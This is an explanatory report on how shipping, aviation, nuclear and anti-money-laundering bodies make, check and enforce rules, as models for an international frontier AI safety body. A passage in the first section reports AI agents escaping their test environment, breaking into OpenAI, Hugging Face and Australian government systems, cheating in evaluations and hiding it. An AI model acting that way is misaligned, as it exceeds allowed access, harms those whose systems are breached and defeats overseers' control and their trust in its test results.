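# International technical bodies for frontier AI safety: models, mandates and relations with sovereign states

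## What is an international technical body, and why is one proposed for frontier AI?

An international technical body is an organisation through which states agree on technical rules for an activity that crosses borders, and sometimes check that members apply them. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) in London does this for ships, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in Montreal does it for aircraft. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects nuclear material to give states confidence that none of it has gone into weapons. Pilots and ships' captains still answer to national authorities under national law, and the international bodies work on what those laws should have in common.

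In 2026 governments, company heads and researchers proposed a similar body for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their proposals range widely, from an office that writes standards to a corps of inspectors, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of international law.

### Consent, and how firmly a rule binds

Sovereignty is a state's legal authority over its own territory. It complicates international rule-making because a rule generally binds a state only if that state has consented to it. If 150 states agree on a design rule for oil tankers, a state outside the agreement has no duty to apply it, though other countries may well apply the rule to that state's tankers in their ports.

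States can agree to arrangements that bind them to different degrees. A treaty, such as the 1944 Chicago Convention that created ICAO, is a written agreement that legally binds a state once the state ratifies it, usually with its parliament's approval. A binding standard is a detailed rule that a body adopts later under powers given by a treaty, so that governments need not negotiate a new treaty whenever the technology changes. A recommendation is non-binding advice. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or a company that creates no legal duty.

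Small differences in wording can separate these. ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices* defines a Standard as a specification whose uniform application is necessary for the safety or regularity of international flight, and to which states "will conform". If uniform application is only "desirable", the specification is a Recommended Practice. A state may still depart from a Standard by notifying ICAO that its own rules differ. In shipping, the distinction depends on the type of document. According to the National Maritime Center's *IMO history process and structure* (2019), a guide from the US Coast Guard's licensing office, IMO conventions bind the states that join them, but the IMO Assembly's recommendations and resolutions do not bind governments, however much their contents matter in practice.

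An international body can influence governments even when its advice is not legally binding. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which a group of governments set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, issues only recommendations. But it publishes lists of countries that fall short, and foreign banks treat customers from those countries with suspicion, so few finance ministers regard the recommendations as optional.

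A body's mandate is what its founding document allows it to do, on which subjects and towards whom. Article 1(a) of the IMO's convention, as reproduced by the study site The Master Mariner, provides for cooperation among governments on "technical matters of all kinds affecting shipping engaged in international trade". The clause covers a broad range of technical subjects, but it only provides for the IMO to deal with governments and gives it no power to order a shipping company to do anything. It also largely excludes ferries that never leave their home waters.

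### Assembly, council, committees, secretariat

Most of these bodies have the same basic structure. An assembly of all members meets every few years to approve the budget and elect a smaller council. The council supervises the work between meetings, expert committees draft the technical texts, and a permanent secretariat runs day-to-day operations.

Each of the IMO's 176 member states has one vote, whatever the size of its fleet, as The Nautical Institute's *The IMO* points out. The Assembly meets every two years and elects a Council of forty. The IMO reserves ten seats for the states with the largest interest in providing shipping services, ten for those with the largest interest in seaborne trade, and twenty for states with special interests in maritime transport, in a mix that covers every major region. Big shipping nations have no veto, and they pay more because contributions depend mainly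 on the tonnage of a country's merchant fleet. The IMO has a small secretariat of some 300 people, and its 2025 budget was about £43 million.

ICAO has 193 member states, an Assembly that normally meets every three years, and an elected Council of 36 states. ICAO and the IMO differ in who adopts their rules, which matters for the design of a new body. *How ICAO works*, a guide from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, describes how the Council adopts ICAO's standards with technical help from an Air Navigation Commission. At the IMO, the Maritime Safety Committee, which is open to every member state, adopts changes to the main safety conventions. Some 160 outside organisations, from shipbuilders to environmental groups, also have consultative status at the IMO, which lets them contribute expertise but not vote.

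Members of an AI body would have to make the same bargain over seats, but they would be far more unequal, since a few companies in the United States and China build most frontier models.

### Writing rules, checking compliance and enforcing

Existing international bodies separate three jobs that the term "international regulator" tends to blur: writing rules, checking compliance and enforcing the rules. ICAO writes many rules, but Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021), an article from the UN's own news service, states that the agency is not a global regulator. It cannot close a country's airspace, shut down a route or condemn an airline for poor safety. ICAO calls the implementation of its standards "a sovereign regulatory responsibility" and refers people with complaints about airlines to their national authority. ICAO lists only two sanctions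 that states can apply through it, both tied to its dispute settlement procedure: members may suspend the voting power of a state in default, and they must bar from their airspace any airline that defies a final ruling.

Checking usually happens in layers. A national authority checks companies, and the international body or other states then check the national authority. Shipping has an extra layer, because the country where the owner registers a ship (the flag state) certifies that it meets the rules, and the country whose port it enters may inspect it again (port state control). For nuclear material, the IAEA uses accounting, monitoring and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

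| Field and body | Who writes the rules | Who checks compliance | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping (IMO) | Member states, in IMO committees and treaty conferences | Flag states and port states check ships; the IMO audits states | Flag states and port states, under their own law |
| Aviation (ICAO) | The 36-state Council | National authorities check airlines; ICAO audits national authorities | National authorities |
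| Nuclear safeguards (IAEA) | The IAEA and each state, in a safeguards agreement | IAEA inspectors | The IAEA's board can report a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions |
| Money laundering (FATF) | FATF member governments | Assessors, mostly from other governments, review each country | National authorities act against banks; the FATF lists weak countries and can call for countermeasures |

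Enforcement, in the last column, is mostly left to states. The IAEA does the most checking of its own, sending inspectors to sites, but any penalty has to come from governments in the Security Council. Proposals for AI have so far followed the same pattern. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a declaration asking states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification (checking by someone other than the party concerned) and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, at which extra duties apply. The declaration therefore covers setting standards and checking, but it proposes a meeting of states in place of enforcement.

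### Why national rules may fall short

"Frontier" is a relative term, and the models it covers change every few months. In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a working paper for the United Nations University, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) noted that there was no agreed way to measure whether a model belongs to the frontier. Regulators often use the amount of computation used in training instead, but Hausenloy and Dennis warned that this proxy would weaken as algorithms became more efficient.

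The case for international rules starts from the fact that people use these models across borders. UN News (2026) reported in July that more than a billion people talk to an AI system every week. Many live outside the host state, the state where the developer is based and whose law it must obey. Their own governments can regulate the service at the point of sale but have little say in how the developer built it. They lose even that control when a developer publishes the model for anyone to download, because, as Hausenloy and Dennis pointed out, people can copy a released model cheaply to any computer and across any border.

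Harm can travel the same way, and an incident in 2026 made this theoretical worry a diplomatic one. Between May and July, AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity work escaped their test environment. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents took part, according to dpa-AFX, and some cheated in their evaluations and tried to hide it. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had caused the breach (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The fullest official account is *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose experts the UN General Assembly appointed.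 It draws on both companies' disclosures and on an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not accept that stopping these agents shows that people will be able to stop more capable ones.

The incident is a weaker argument for international rules than its fame suggests, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States and American law could in principle have dealt with it. A later disclosure supports the argument better. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that on 23 September Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australian law may punish an intrusion after the fact, but it gives Australia little control over how a company in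 San Francisco trains and contains its agents.

The Panel concluded more generally that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". The point about patterns is hard to dispute, but it supports a fairly modest step, which is pooling incident reports. States could do that with a common format and some trust, without binding rules.

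Competition between states makes a stronger case for binding rules. A government that imposes strict duties on its developers bears all the resulting loss of investment or ground to rivals, while everyone benefits from the added safety. Each government therefore has a reason to hold back and hope that others will act. Hausenloy and Dennis called this a "tragedy of the commons", after the shared pasture that herders overgraze because restraint by one helps only the rest. A common minimum standard would remove the advantage of being lax. Frontier developers need data centres, electricity and specialised staff, so they cannot change country as easily as a shipowner changes flags, although governments voice the fear that they will leave. Even if no developer moves, a government worried about a rival's lead may decline to regulate.

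Companies have their own reason to want common rules. The newsletter Regroup Playbook, which argues for an "ICAO for AI", cites an International Chamber of Commerce warning that differing national AI standards are already raising the cost of doing business. The newsletter adds that firms offering to audit AI models have no globally recognised benchmark to audit against.

In the General Assembly's annual debate of September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. *The Takeaway Day 6* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, gave these figures when closing the debate and said that AI had come up more often than climate change or human rights. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used his last address to ask for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with "credible and independent oversight" (Slodkowski,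 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*). Rahman's figures measure attention to AI, some of which was hostile.

### The case for leaving it to states

President Trump told the same Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control the technology and said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council the next day that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

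A serious argument close to this position starts from the fact, also cited by advocates of an international body, that frontier development is concentrated in very few places. On this argument, good law in two or three host states would cover most of the danger, and seeking the consent of 190 others would mostly add delay. A national regulator can demand documents, enter premises and impose fines, while an international body can do so only if states give it the power. Governments can meanwhile share test methods and incident reports, and copy whatever works. Washington has not refused all cooperation of this sort. Slodkowski reported that it had proposed to Beijing a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents with national security implications. States without developers of their own can also attach conditions to sales in their markets, as the European Union does. But such conditions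 are harder to apply to a model still under test than to a product on sale, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under test.

Some who want the UN involved share the doubts about a regulator. Hausenloy and Dennis found that every existing institutional model fell short on enforceability, agility or fit, and judged that the UN lacked the technical capacity to oversee frontier models. They advised it to build norms and consensus instead. The UN has set up its Scientific Panel since their 2023 paper, but the Panel assesses evidence and does not regulate. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, drew another conclusion from the break-in. He told Axios that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and he called for open collaboration and broad access to AI for defenders, without proposing a regulator.

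Much of this disagreement is about how far other countries can rely on the host states. National regulation with shared good practice is enough if the host states regulate well and other countries can see that they do. The Australian or Kenyan government may be willing to believe that American rules are sound, but at present it has little evidence beyond American assurances. Aviation faced a similar problem, because every country has to let in aircraft certified by other countries.

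## How do shipping and aviation bodies make rules that sovereign states accept?

In late 1944, delegates from more than fifty countries met in Chicago to settle how civil aircraft would fly between countries after the war. The war had left long-range aircraft, radar and many new airfields, but the agreements on international flight predated it and were inconsistent with one another. American delegates asked for "freedom in the air" and hoped to profit from their country's lead in building aircraft. British delegates, who feared that American airlines would take over the world's routes, called for "order in the air" and proposed an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares.

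The delegates never settled their argument over routes and landing rights, which governments have since traded mainly in bilateral deals, such as the one Britain and the United States signed in Bermuda in 1946. In the technical subcommittees, delegates agreed on common standards for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. Fiorello La Guardia, the mayor of New York and an American delegate, joked to reporters that everybody was against bad weather. Governments signed the Chicago Convention on 7 December 1944, and ICAO was established in April 1947.

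The joke largely explains the outcome. An authority over routes and fares would have decided whose airlines made money, whereas every airline gains when all weather stations report in the same format. Chicago is therefore a more encouraging precedent for AI rules such as a common format for incident reports, which resembles the weather standards, than for rules such as a limit on training. A training limit would hurt the leading developers more than anyone else, and governments would probably fight over it as they fought over routes.

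### What states agreed to at Chicago

In Article 1 of the Convention, the member states recognise that every state has "complete and exclusive" sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. Under Article 6, a scheduled foreign airline may enter that airspace only with the state's permission.

Article 3 limits the Convention to civil aircraft. Aircraft in military, customs or police service count as state aircraft, and ICAO's standards do not apply to them. Governments promised only to have regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for state aircraft, and to get another country's permission before flying state aircraft over it.

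Article 33 of the Chicago Convention provides the main practical benefit of ICAO membership. The state that registers an aircraft certifies it as airworthy and licenses its crew. Every other member must accept those certificates and licences as valid, as long as the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Without this mutual recognition, an airline serving forty countries might need forty inspections of the same aircraft.

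In Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, states undertake to work together towards the highest practicable degree of uniformity in their rules. "Practicable" leaves room for exceptions. Under Article 38, a state that cannot comply with a standard, or that considers a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO of the difference, and this notice is known as a filed difference. The state needs nobody's approval, but its aircraft may face restrictions abroad. Under Articles 39 and 40, an aircraft that falls short of an airworthiness standard must have the shortfall noted on its certificate, and may fly abroad only with the permission of each state it enters. Article 12 allows no differences over the high seas, where no state has territory and ICAO's rules of the air apply.

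ICAO's founders put the technical detail in annexes, which ICAO can amend without reopening the treaty. There are now 19 annexes. Together with a related set of procedures, they contain more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices.

### How an aviation standard takes effect

Under Article 90, two thirds of the 36-state Council must vote for a standard to adopt it. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of the 193 member states (at least 97) register their disapproval. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Council Decision (EU) 2023/746* (2025) describes this formal vote as unusual, since the Council settles most other business by consensus.

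A minor change adopted in 2025 illustrates the procedure. ICAO's meteorology panel wanted to drop the requirement to send pilots a separate notice about space weather, such as solar storms that disturb radio, because the notice caused confusion alongside the standard advisories. The nineteen experts of the Air Navigation Commission first considered the change in November 2022. ICAO asked governments for comments in January 2023 and received 79 replies, 74 of them from states. The Commission finished its review in June 2024, and the Council adopted the amendment on 2 April 2025.

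ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 44 to Annex 15* (2025), the letter sent to every government two weeks later, gave states until 4 August to disapprove and until 27 October to file differences. The new text applied from 27 November 2025. ICAO warned in the letter that it would treat a government's failure to reply as not disapproving. Removing one notice took three years from first review to application. ICAO says a standard usually takes about two years from proposal to adoption, and states can add about eight months before it applies.

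A government that disapproves an amendment but is in the minority must still separately file a difference if it does not intend to comply. ICAO describes the standards as having "conditional binding force", meaning that they bind a state except where it has filed a difference. According to *ICAO Amendment Process*, an undated guide, a majority of states has never disapproved an amendment. This is plausible because 97 governments would have to object in writing within about four months.

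States use filed differences much more. By 2024, 188 of them had notified differences through ICAO's electronic system. ICAO sorts these into national rules that are stricter than the standard, rules that reach the same end by other means, and rules that are weaker or missing, so a long list of differences does not prove that a state's rules are lax. The European Commission's report counted ten cases between 2023 and mid-2025 in which EU law departed from newly adopted standards, some only because EU legislation was late. In a separate proposal, the European Commission (2025) dealt with differences to file against ICAO's carbon-offsetting standards for airlines.

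The system's weakness is that it depends on states to report their own differences from the standards. ICAO acknowledges in its letter that its Assembly and Council have repeatedly found these notices late or out of date. According to a summary of an ICAO manual in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, ICAO's audits had found that more than 70 per cent of states had no effective system for identifying and notifying differences. The figure is undated and may have improved. Still, when a state has filed no difference from a standard, a foreign regulator cannot tell whether the state complies or has never compared the standard with its own law.

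### Tacit acceptance at sea

The main treaty on shipping safety is the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (1974), known as SOLAS. Governments adopted the first version in 1914, two years after the *Titanic* sank. A state that joins agrees to pass whatever laws are needed to give SOLAS full effect, and to apply them to ships that fly its flag.

The previous version, from 1960, was almost impossible to update. An amendment came into force only after two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it, a rule known as express acceptance. Governments adopted amendments six times between 1966 and 1973, but according to *Conventions*, a guide on the IMO's website, none received enough acceptances. In 1974 they had to adopt a new convention to bring in the changes.

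Opposition need not have been the cause. Under express acceptance, a government with no objection must still formally accept an amendment, often with its parliament's involvement, and the amendment can fail because ministries are busy with other things. The number of acceptances needed also rises as more states join a treaty. The 1974 convention needed 25 states, with half of the world's merchant tonnage between them, to enter into force. By May 2016 it had 162 parties, so a two-thirds rule would have required 108 formal acceptances for each amendment, even a change to a lifeboat standard.

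Tacit acceptance reverses the default, so that an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. Article VIII of SOLAS, which South Africa reproduces in a schedule to its *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*, lays down the procedure:

1. A government proposes an amendment, and the IMO's secretary-general circulates it at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
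2. The committee, which SOLAS parties outside the IMO may join for this purpose, adopts the amendment by two thirds of the parties present and voting. At least a third of all parties must be present.
3. The secretary-general sends the adopted text to every party. It counts as accepted after two years, or after another period of at least one year that the committee has chosen.
4. The amendment fails if more than one third of the parties object within that period, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of world tonnage.
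5. If it survives, it enters into force six months later for every party that has not objected.

With 162 parties, 55 objections would block an amendment. The tonnage test lets far fewer states block one, because a handful of large registries, led by Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, account for more than half of the world fleet. They have this power because a safety rule that left out half of the world's shipping would achieve little and would put the ships that obeyed it at a disadvantage.

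A single state can also avoid being bound by a SOLAS amendment if it objects and does not withdraw the objection, but other parties may then refuse to honour its ships' certificates on the matters the amendment covers. A state that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, during which other parties must keep accepting its certificates.

The usual legal argument for treating a state's silence as consent is that the state agreed to the procedure when it joined SOLAS and can still object to each amendment. Abashidze's *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions* presents this procedure, known as tacit acceptance, as a way to keep treaties up to date with a changing industry. The argument is legally sound but less satisfactory in practice for a small maritime ministry. A government with three officials to read every amendment may be silent because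 nobody has read the amendment.

States have accepted this bargain only for technical detail. Amendments to the articles of SOLAS, or to the general provisions in the first chapter of its annex, still need express acceptance by two thirds of the parties, as do amendments to the IMO's founding treaty. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* (1993), changes to that treaty that the Assembly adopted in November 1993 came into force in November 2002. The legal database i-law, under *Amendments to Articles 16, 17, 18, 19 and 81* (2021), lists a further set from December 2021 as not yet in force. Aviation has had similar delays. ICAO's Assembly voted in 1990 to enlarge the Council from 33 to 36 seats, and the foreword to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) shows the change still waiting for ratifications a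 decade later.

By contrast, the IMO says that SOLAS amendments under tacit acceptance generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. This makes it important, when designing an AI body, to decide early which rules belong in the treaty and which in an annex. States could revise a capability threshold within a couple of years if it were in an annex, but it might stay unchanged for a decade if it were in the body of the treaty.

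### A rule about lost containers

Ships lose containers overboard in bad weather, and some drift just below the surface, where a yacht or fishing boat can hit them. The World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, estimated that an average of 1,382 were lost each year between 2008 and 2019, out of some 226 million shipped annually. In the winter of 2020–21, ships lost almost 3,000 containers in five incidents in the North Pacific, about 1,900 of them in a single accident. Captains already had to report direct dangers to navigation and the loss of dangerous goods, but no international rule explicitly required them to report every lost container.

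These figures come from a paper to the IMO, *Standardized procedure for reporting the loss of containers* (2022), in which 34 states, the European Commission and four industry and sailing bodies proposed such a rule. The table shows the rule's progress from first suggestion to entry into force. The exact day of adoption comes from a Hong Kong Marine Department notice to shipowners, *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2024).

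| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2014 | France and Spain suggest mandatory reports to an IMO sub-committee |
| November 2020 | The Maritime Safety Committee receives a proposal from Vanuatu to take up the subject |
| May 2021 | The committee agrees to put it on its work programme |
| June 2022 | The 34 states and their partners submit a draft text |
| September 2022 | The sub-committee agrees a draft and chooses 1 January 2026 as the starting date |
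| June 2023 | The committee approves the draft |
| September 2023 | The IMO circulates it to all governments |
| 23 May 2024 | The committee adopts it |
| 1 July 2025 | The period for objections ends, and the amendment counts as accepted |
| 1 January 2026 | The rule enters into force |

According to the IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026*, the captain of a ship that loses a container must now inform nearby ships, the nearest coastal state and the flag state. The flag state must report the loss to the IMO.

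The container rule entered into force nineteen months after adoption, in line with the IMO's usual figure. But by the time it was adopted, almost ten years had passed since the French and Spanish suggestion, and three and a half since Vanuatu's proposal came before the committee. Tacit acceptance shortens only the last stage, not the years in which governments decide whether a subject deserves attention and negotiate the wording. Scheduling adds further delays. The sub-committee's summary, the IMO's *Sub-Committee on Carriage of Cargoes and Containers (CCC 8), 8th session* (2022), gave autumn 2023 as the expected adoption date, about half a year too early. The IMO also normally groups SOLAS amendments into a four-year cycle. *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 108th Session* (IMO, 2024) records that the container rule passed under a midterm exception, while new towing requirements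 from the same meeting will not apply until January 2028.

The rule did not automatically become law everywhere on 1 January 2026. British regulations from 2020 bring most future changes to this chapter of SOLAS into British law, but officials found that the wording did not cover this one, according to the government notice *Upcoming SOLAS Chapter V amendment reporting loss of containers at sea*. The *Consultation feedback report* from AMSA, Australia's maritime safety authority, describes how Australia had to rewrite one of its marine orders to make the duty enforceable.

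Shipping can tolerate this pace because ships last for decades. In frontier AI, a rule that specified a particular test or amount of computation could be obsolete before it took effect. An AI body that adopted tacit acceptance would therefore need shorter objection periods, or standards that state an aim and leave the method to guidance that experts can update more easily.

### Votes, dues and the industry's part

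ICAO's Assembly elects the Council in three groups: eleven states of chief importance in air transport, twelve that contribute most to facilities for air navigation, and thirteen chosen so that every region is represented. The other 157 members have no vote on standards, but they can comment on drafts, join a majority in disapproving a standard, or file differences. At the IMO, any party to SOLAS may vote on its amendments, and 112 delegations presented valid credentials at the May 2024 session that adopted the container rule.

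According to the European Commission's report, EU members of ICAO's Council must follow a common EU position when they vote. Preparing that position usually takes two or three months, but ICAO may issue the final text only ten working days before a vote. The Europeans once had to ask the Council's president to postpone a vote, a request the report calls extremely rare. An AI body would face the same problem, since the EU has its own AI law.

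ICAO's Assembly sets members' dues mainly by their capacity to pay and partly by their importance in aviation. The IMO's dues depend mostly on shipping tonnage, so Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands pay more than many far richer countries. Their tonnage also counts when states try to block a SOLAS amendment, but it gives them no extra votes when the committee adopts one.

Companies have no vote in either body, but they take part well before the vote. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the working groups and panels that draft aviation standards generally consist of specialists from both governments and industry. The international pilots' federation, writing in its magazine InterPilot (2016), stressed the need to send the same representative to panel meetings consistently, because it could comment only in a very limited way at its last chance, the Commission's final review.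 A group that cannot afford to attend for years will have little effect on the text. In shipping, industry associations can submit papers jointly with governments and speak in committee.

Campaigners have long complained that this gives shipowners too much influence over the IMO, and the container rule offers some support for that complaint. Vanuatu first proposed physical devices for locating lost containers. The shipowners' association BIMCO (2020) backed mandatory reports but not mandatory locators, and the 2022 draft, which BIMCO co-sponsored, mentioned detection systems only for ships that had them. The final rule requires a report but no new equipment. The World Shipping Council applauded the rule after its adoption, according to Maritime Professional's *World Shipping Council Welcomes New SOLAS Regulations* (2024).

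It would be rash to call this capture, because Vanuatu itself co-sponsored the draft without mandatory locators, as did coastal states such as Australia and New Zealand that have to deal with the wreckage. Tracking a world fleet of more than 25 million containers to find about 1,400 a year may be poor value. Defenders of the industry's role say it has expertise that governments lack, and the case also supports them. At the 2024 session, the World Shipping Council's observer warned that the new reports might duplicate those due under a separate convention on wrecks, and the committee referred the question to its lawyers.

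It is more troubling that the governments' estimate of annual losses came from the World Shipping Council's own survey of its member companies. Regulators had to ask the firms they proposed to regulate how large the problem was. An AI body would depend even more on frontier developers, who hold most of the test results on their models, unless it or its members could run their own tests.

### Why states stay in

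Both systems protect sovereignty in three ways. States can opt out of a rule by filing a difference or an objection. They also enforce the rules themselves and, according to the IMO, set the penalties for their own ships. Finally, the Chicago Convention exempts military aircraft and SOLAS exempts warships.

The military exclusion may be the hardest of these to transfer to AI. Fighters and airliners are separate machines, so governments could accept international rules for airliners and keep control of fighters, but a company can sell the same AI model to a bank and to a defence ministry. If an AI body exempted military use, as governments would almost certainly demand, it would need to specify whether the exemption covered only what an army does with a model or also how the developer trained and tested it. The broader exemption would put much of frontier AI development outside the body's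 rules.

Two other features encourage states to follow the same rules without requiring them to. Because silence counts as consent, a government must act to opt out of a rule rather than to adopt it, as express acceptance required. Mutual recognition has a stronger effect because it gives even states that value their independence a good commercial reason to keep to the common minimum. A government may lower its aircraft standards whenever it likes, but other states then no longer have to accept its airlines' certificates.

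At present, opting out of a common AI standard would have no such consequence. A developer does not need a certificate from its home government to offer a model abroad, and nothing would happen at the border if that government ignored an international rule. For this to change, many importing states would have to act together to require certificates.

Recognition also depends on trust that the issuing state applies its own requirements. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention obliges a state to accept a foreign certificate if the requirements behind it meet ICAO's minimum. But a country can have excellent requirements in law and too few inspectors to apply them, and its certificates won't show this.

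## Who checks that states comply, and what follows if they do not?

In 1999 ICAO began sending auditors to check whether national aviation authorities, which license airlines, followed the rules. Accidents had been rising since the late 1980s, and growing traffic threatened to increase them further. The auditors examine each authority's laws, staffing and inspection records, but do not inspect airlines. If the authority has let an airline fly, they look for evidence of how it reached that decision and how it has checked the airline since.

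This lets an international body supervise an industry over which it has no legal power, and it takes few people. At the end of 2024, the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme had 114 auditors on its roster and relied on governments to lend it experts.

### Marking a government's work

According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, a state's oversight system has eight "critical elements". The state must set up five of them: an aviation law, detailed regulations, a working authority, qualified technical staff, and guidance for staff and industry. The other three are the authority's duties to license and certify, to monitor those it has licensed, and to resolve the safety problems it finds.

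Auditors test these elements with a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. The questions cover eight areas, from pilots' licences to accident investigation. The auditors mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory, and leave out questions that do not apply, such as those on aircraft design in a country that builds no aircraft. The result is a percentage called effective implementation:

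effective implementation = (satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions) × 100

ICAO gives a state with 490 satisfactory answers to 700 applicable questions a score of 70 per cent. Every question has the same weight, so a gap in training records can lower the score as much as a failure to inspect. ICAO calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

The world average rose from about 62 per cent in 2014 to just under 69 per cent at the end of 2024, and ICAO put it at 69 per cent for 2025. The table shows the more revealing averages for single elements at the end of 2024, for the world and two of ICAO's seven regions.

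| Element (average score, %) | World | Europe and North Atlantic | Western and Central Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 78.3 | 84.5 | 82.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 63.2 | 67.3 | 61.0 |
| Continuing surveillance | 63.1 | 76.8 | 48.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | 57.1 | 70.5 | 35.7 |

Western and Central African states have almost caught up with Europe in passing aviation laws, but they score about half as high on resolving the problems their inspectors find. Copying a good law costs little, but an inspectorate needs salaries every year and enough independence to ground a well-connected airline.

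Scores for individual countries vary more widely still. An ICAO working paper (2026) lists Asia and Pacific scores for aerodromes alone, with Singapore at 100 per cent and Micronesia below 1 per cent. Some figures are very old. South Korea's 98 per cent came from an audit in May 2008, and ICAO scheduled the next one for December 2026.

The age of its audit results is a general weakness of the programme. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audits and related activities in 2025, and seven postponements. At that rate ICAO would need almost ten years to reach all 193 members once. Serkan Simitcioglu, who joined ICAO in 2026 as deputy director in charge of the programme, saw a "clear need to explore" time limits on old results, though ICAO had taken no decision. Auditors identified 2,862 deficiencies in 2025 and closed 985. By the start of that year the programme had reached 187 states, which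 according to ICAO oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic.

A state can raise its score quickly by working through its list of deficiencies. Nigeria's rose from 70 per cent in 2023 to 91 per cent after a follow-up mission in April 2026, the trade site Logistafrica reports in *Nigeria*. It is harder to establish whether a higher score means safer flying. The number of fatal accidents is well below ICAO's projection from the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999, but aircraft and navigation equipment also improved, and the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the audits. ICAO also found that some authorities write their technical guidance to mirror the audit questions, which may raise a score without improving inspections.

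ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" only when a state lets the holder of a licence or approval keep using it without meeting minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. A low score alone does not meet this definition. ICAO tells all its members about any significant safety concern and sends a team to confirm that the state has dealt with it.

### The penalty comes from large markets

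The United States and the European Union impose a penalty that ICAO cannot, by controlling which foreign airlines may fly to them. Before the US Department of Transportation gives a foreign airline a permit, it asks the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to evaluate the airline's home regulator, according to the FAA's outline of the process. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes the evaluation, which uses ICAO's eight elements and assesses the country's ability to apply ICAO's standards, not the quality of any one airline.

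FAA rates the authority Category 1 if it meets ICAO standards and Category 2 if it does not (*IASA Results Definitions*). Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing services to the United States under closer American supervision, but may not expand or change them with their own aircraft. Airlines that do not yet fly there cannot start unless they hire aircraft and crew from a country in good standing. In April 2025, FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2.

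India's case shows how an ICAO audit can lead to a penalty from another state's regulator. In December 2012 ICAO raised two significant safety concerns about India, on operations and airworthiness, and in August 2013 it confirmed that India had resolved them. According to ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026), those concerns led the FAA to make its own assessment that September. The FAA moved India to Category 2 in January 2014, five months after ICAO's confirmation. The main finding was a shortage of full-time flight operations inspectors, according to Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight*. India regained Category 1 in April 2015, and the FAA completed another audit of India on 20 November 2026.

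Mexico spent longer in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023. Crónica's *México, bajo la lupa de EU con nueva evaluación de seguridad aérea* (2026) adds that American airlines may not sell seats under their own flight numbers on flights operated by a downgraded country's airlines. When the FAA returned in August 2026, it checked 339 items and made 21 observations. Mexico has kept its Category 1 rating pending a final result in February 2027 (Cuarto Poder's *Mantiene México categoría 1 en seguridad aérea*).

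The European Union bans airlines outright. Its list, which began in 2006, contained 154 airlines after the June 2026 update. *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why* (Delpero, 2026) attributes 126 of the bans to weak state oversight in 16 countries. Another 22 are Russian, and only six are on the list for faults of their own. The Union can also list an airline that never flies to Europe, as a warning to travellers.

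The European Union banned Air Tanzania in December 2024 and every other Tanzanian airline in June 2025, after assessing the country's oversight. As TanzaniaInvest's *EU Ban on 34 Tanzania Airlines Remains in Place* notes, an airline on the list has not necessarily failed any assessment itself. A well-run airline can therefore suffer for its government's failings, which gives it a strong reason to press for a better regulator. European experts visited in September 2026, and the EU's aviation safety agency has set aside 2 million euros to help. Recovery can be slow. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) announced the removal of all Kyrgyz airlines from the list in recognition of twenty years of progress.

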